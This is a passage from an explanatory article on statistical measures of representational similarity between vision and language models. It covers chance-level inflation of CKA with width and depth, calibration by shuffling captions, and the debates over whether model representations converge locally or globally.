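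The numerator depends on the covariances between every feature of one network and every feature of the other. Suppose that all the features are independent and have a variance of 1. The covariance of two features then averages zero, but in a sample of n images it will usually be slightly above or below zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). With d_x features in one network and d_y in the other, the squared covariances add up to an average of

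$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1} .$$

The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly. For two unrelated networks with d normally distributed features each, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of images. With 1,024 images, CKA would be 0.11 for networks with 128 features, 0.50 with 1,024, and 0.80 with 4,096.

Features in real networks are correlated, so the inflation depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact chance level for linear CKA as the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensionalities, divided by n − 1. Effective dimensionality is the quantity that Elmoznino and Bonner measured.

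Depth inflates scores further because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. If chance scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 averages about 0.125 and the best of 1,000 about 0.132. In practice, scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, but deeper networks still provide more chances for a high score.

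The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. If two lists of k neighbours are unrelated, each item on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01.

### Calibrating against shuffled pairings

To find the chance level for any measure, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each one belongs to the wrong photograph. Both networks keep their activity patterns, their widths and their layers, and only the pairing changes. The procedure has four steps:

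1. Compare all pairs of layers with the correct pairing and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the captions, compare all the layers again and record the new best score. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Sort all the best scores, including the one for the correct pairing, and take the value at the 95% point as the threshold.
4. Subtract the threshold from the correct pairing's score and divide by one minus the threshold. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

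Suppose we shuffle only 19 times, which gives 20 scores including the correct pairing's. The threshold is the 19th smallest score. If the correct pairing scores 0.40 and the best shuffled pairing scores 0.25, the threshold is 0.25 and the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. A wider model might score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. Its calibrated score is also 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.20, so width alone could explain its higher raw score.

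Each shuffle has to be the same for every layer. Suppose a language model has two identical layers, and each layer's score after a shuffle is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If both layers receive the same shuffle, they get the same score, and the better one averages 0.20. If each layer has its own shuffle, there is a three in four chance that at least one scores 0.3, so the better one averages 0.25. The correct pairing is the same in every layer, so separate shuffles would set the threshold too high and could hide a real match.

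### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. They then calculated how strongly the scores rose with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
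| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs of models scored significantly higher than shuffled pairings on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so vision and language models share some structure by either measure. Calibration weakened the evidence that this shared structure grows with capability when the measure uses all the distances.

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how close. Their evidence is that, for most pairs of models, scores were no better than chance on a version of CKA that gives weight only to very small distances.

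The re-analysis does not overturn the original result, since Huh and colleagues based their case on neighbour overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that they had found only a weak trend with CKA. But the re-analysis limits what a structuralist about sensory qualities can conclude. From the two nearest neighbours of each of eight hues, we can reconstruct the order of the colour circle, but not the uneven spacing it would need to pass Kleiner's symmetry test.

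### Disputes over global structure

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap changes two things at once. CKA covers the whole space and depends on the sizes of distances, while neighbour overlap is local and does not depend on those sizes. The paper therefore adds a global measure that does not depend on them either, the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest total length of links.

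For the same 204 pairs, tree overlap also remained after calibration and generally rose with the models' size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. As they increased this penalty, the neighbour and tree scores fell at nearly the same rate. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but the trend with model size also weakened. They conclude that networks agree on which items are related at both scales, but agree much less on the distances between them.

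However, a spanning tree also reflects local structure, because it contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If it left out such a link, we could add it, remove a longer link from the resulting loop and get a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision and a language model were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but with no established trend with model size. The evidence for growing global agreement therefore comes mostly from nearest neighbours.

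Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration really removed the trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match. The scores and thresholds in this example are invented:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that matches: score and its own threshold | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.10 |
| Layer that barely matches: score and its own threshold | 0.17 and 0.15 | 0.46 and 0.45 |
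| Calibrated score of the best layer, using the higher threshold | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The match has improved, but the calibrated score has fallen because another layer now uses many more dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although only three sizes were available. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four families.

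This explanation is incomplete. The researchers predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend still reversed. Normalising the activity differently also reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer in the BLOOMZ family.

The results for unbiased CKA are also hard to reconcile. This version uses a formula to subtract the chance level, so unrelated networks score zero on average at any width, and calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in each family, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The two studies calculated the trends differently, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap. It therefore remains unclear whether global structure converges.

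### How local are ten neighbours?

Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving match is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in a small collection even the nearest items can be quite different. They kept the original 1,024 items but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that they always made up the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

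A simple example reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose both networks sort 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64, but arrange the items within each category at random. Each item's ten nearest neighbours then come from the 63 others in its category, so the overlap is 10/63, or 0.16. This is higher than the 0.135 that the real models reached, even though these two networks share only the categories. With about a million items in the same 16 categories, the overlap for ten neighbours falls to 0.00015, while the overlap for the nearest 1% stays at 0.16.

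The real models' score of 0.008 is well above what 16 categories would produce with 15 million items, so the models must agree on something finer than those categories. But some of this agreement comes from near-duplicate images that Koepke and colleagues' filter missed. Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the fall in the score to the finer scale of the comparison. This fits the argument that the original test measured coarse structure. The stability of same-modality pairs suggests that networks can agree on finer structure when they receive the same kind of data.

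A separate test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supports this interpretation. RSA gave a correlation of 0.75 between vision and language when it used only the three largest components of each network's activity, and 0.55 when it used all of them. Networks of the same modality agreed on the smaller components, so these were not just noise. More detailed captions improved the match between vision and language, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words.

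Koepke and colleagues also found that among recent language models, better reasoning no longer came with a closer match to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to poor captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They tested 21 language models on several image collections and correlated neighbour overlap with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. The latter was still 0.66 after calibration, and fell only to 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on a mathematics test, so it may track knowledge of the world more closely than general capability.

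Shuffling shows whether a score is above chance, but not whether it is large. To judge the size of the scores, Herbst and colleagues compared them with those of other pairs of networks. On the detailed descriptions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had an overlap above 0.3. CLIP, which learned to match images with text, reached 0.29, and a newer model of this kind reached 0.45. Pairs of networks of the same modality reached about 0.5. Separately trained networks can therefore match across modalities as well as some jointly trained ones, but they are clearly less alike than two vision models or two language models.

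### What shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling the captions destroys every connection between captions and photographs, so any connection can produce a score above chance. Suppose the vision model in the example with 16 categories recognises maps by their pale backgrounds, and the language model recognises their captions by the word "map". The two models would easily score above chance even if neither represented what a map is. Dujmović and colleagues' pixel-reading networks would too, because their similarities followed the true categories.

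*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If horses usually cause a certain mental state, but cows on dark nights sometimes cause it too, then the state covaries best with "horse or cow on a dark night". So covariation alone can't explain why the state represents horses and is wrong about the cow. Likewise, a match between two networks' similarities doesn't determine what either network represents. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which is close to Paßler and Doerig's requirement that later stages exploit a structure.

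A restricted shuffle can rule out some rival explanations. If we exchange captions only within the 16 categories, the shuffled overlap is also 0.16, and the match disappears after calibration. Any match that remained in real networks would have to come from structure within the categories. But the analyst has to know the categories, just as crossed stimuli require a list of features.

Shuffles must also be restricted when items are not independent. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee against false positives requires exchangeable items, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if there were no real relation. Sentences recorded one after another are not exchangeable, because shuffling them destroys any slow drift in the signal. Shuffling whole passages would preserve the drift within each passage.

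Untrained networks and simple features provide different comparisons:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings | Both systems' activity, widths and numbers of layers | The link between corresponding items | Is the match greater than chance? |
| Shuffling within categories | The link between categories as well | The link between individual items | Do the systems agree on more than the categories? |
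| Untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and their pairing | Everything the network learned | Did training improve the match? |
| Simple features | Named properties, such as sentence length | Everything else in the network | Does the match require more than these properties? |

Untrained networks are still a useful comparison, even though Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when two unrelated random networks received the same random inputs. That result is surprising, because wide random layers preserve the similarities among their inputs. The likely reason is that random inputs with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so there was little structure to preserve. Photographs differ in brightness, layout and colour, so two untrained networks that see the same photographs could match far better than chance.

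The random layer that arranged six colours in a circle shows how the result can depend on the comparison. There are 60 ways to order six colours around a circle, so shuffled names give the right order only 1.7% of the time, and the layer passes the shuffling test at the usual 5% level. But the layer is itself an untrained network, so it has no advantage over one. The red, green and blue values in the colour codes also produce the same circle without any network.
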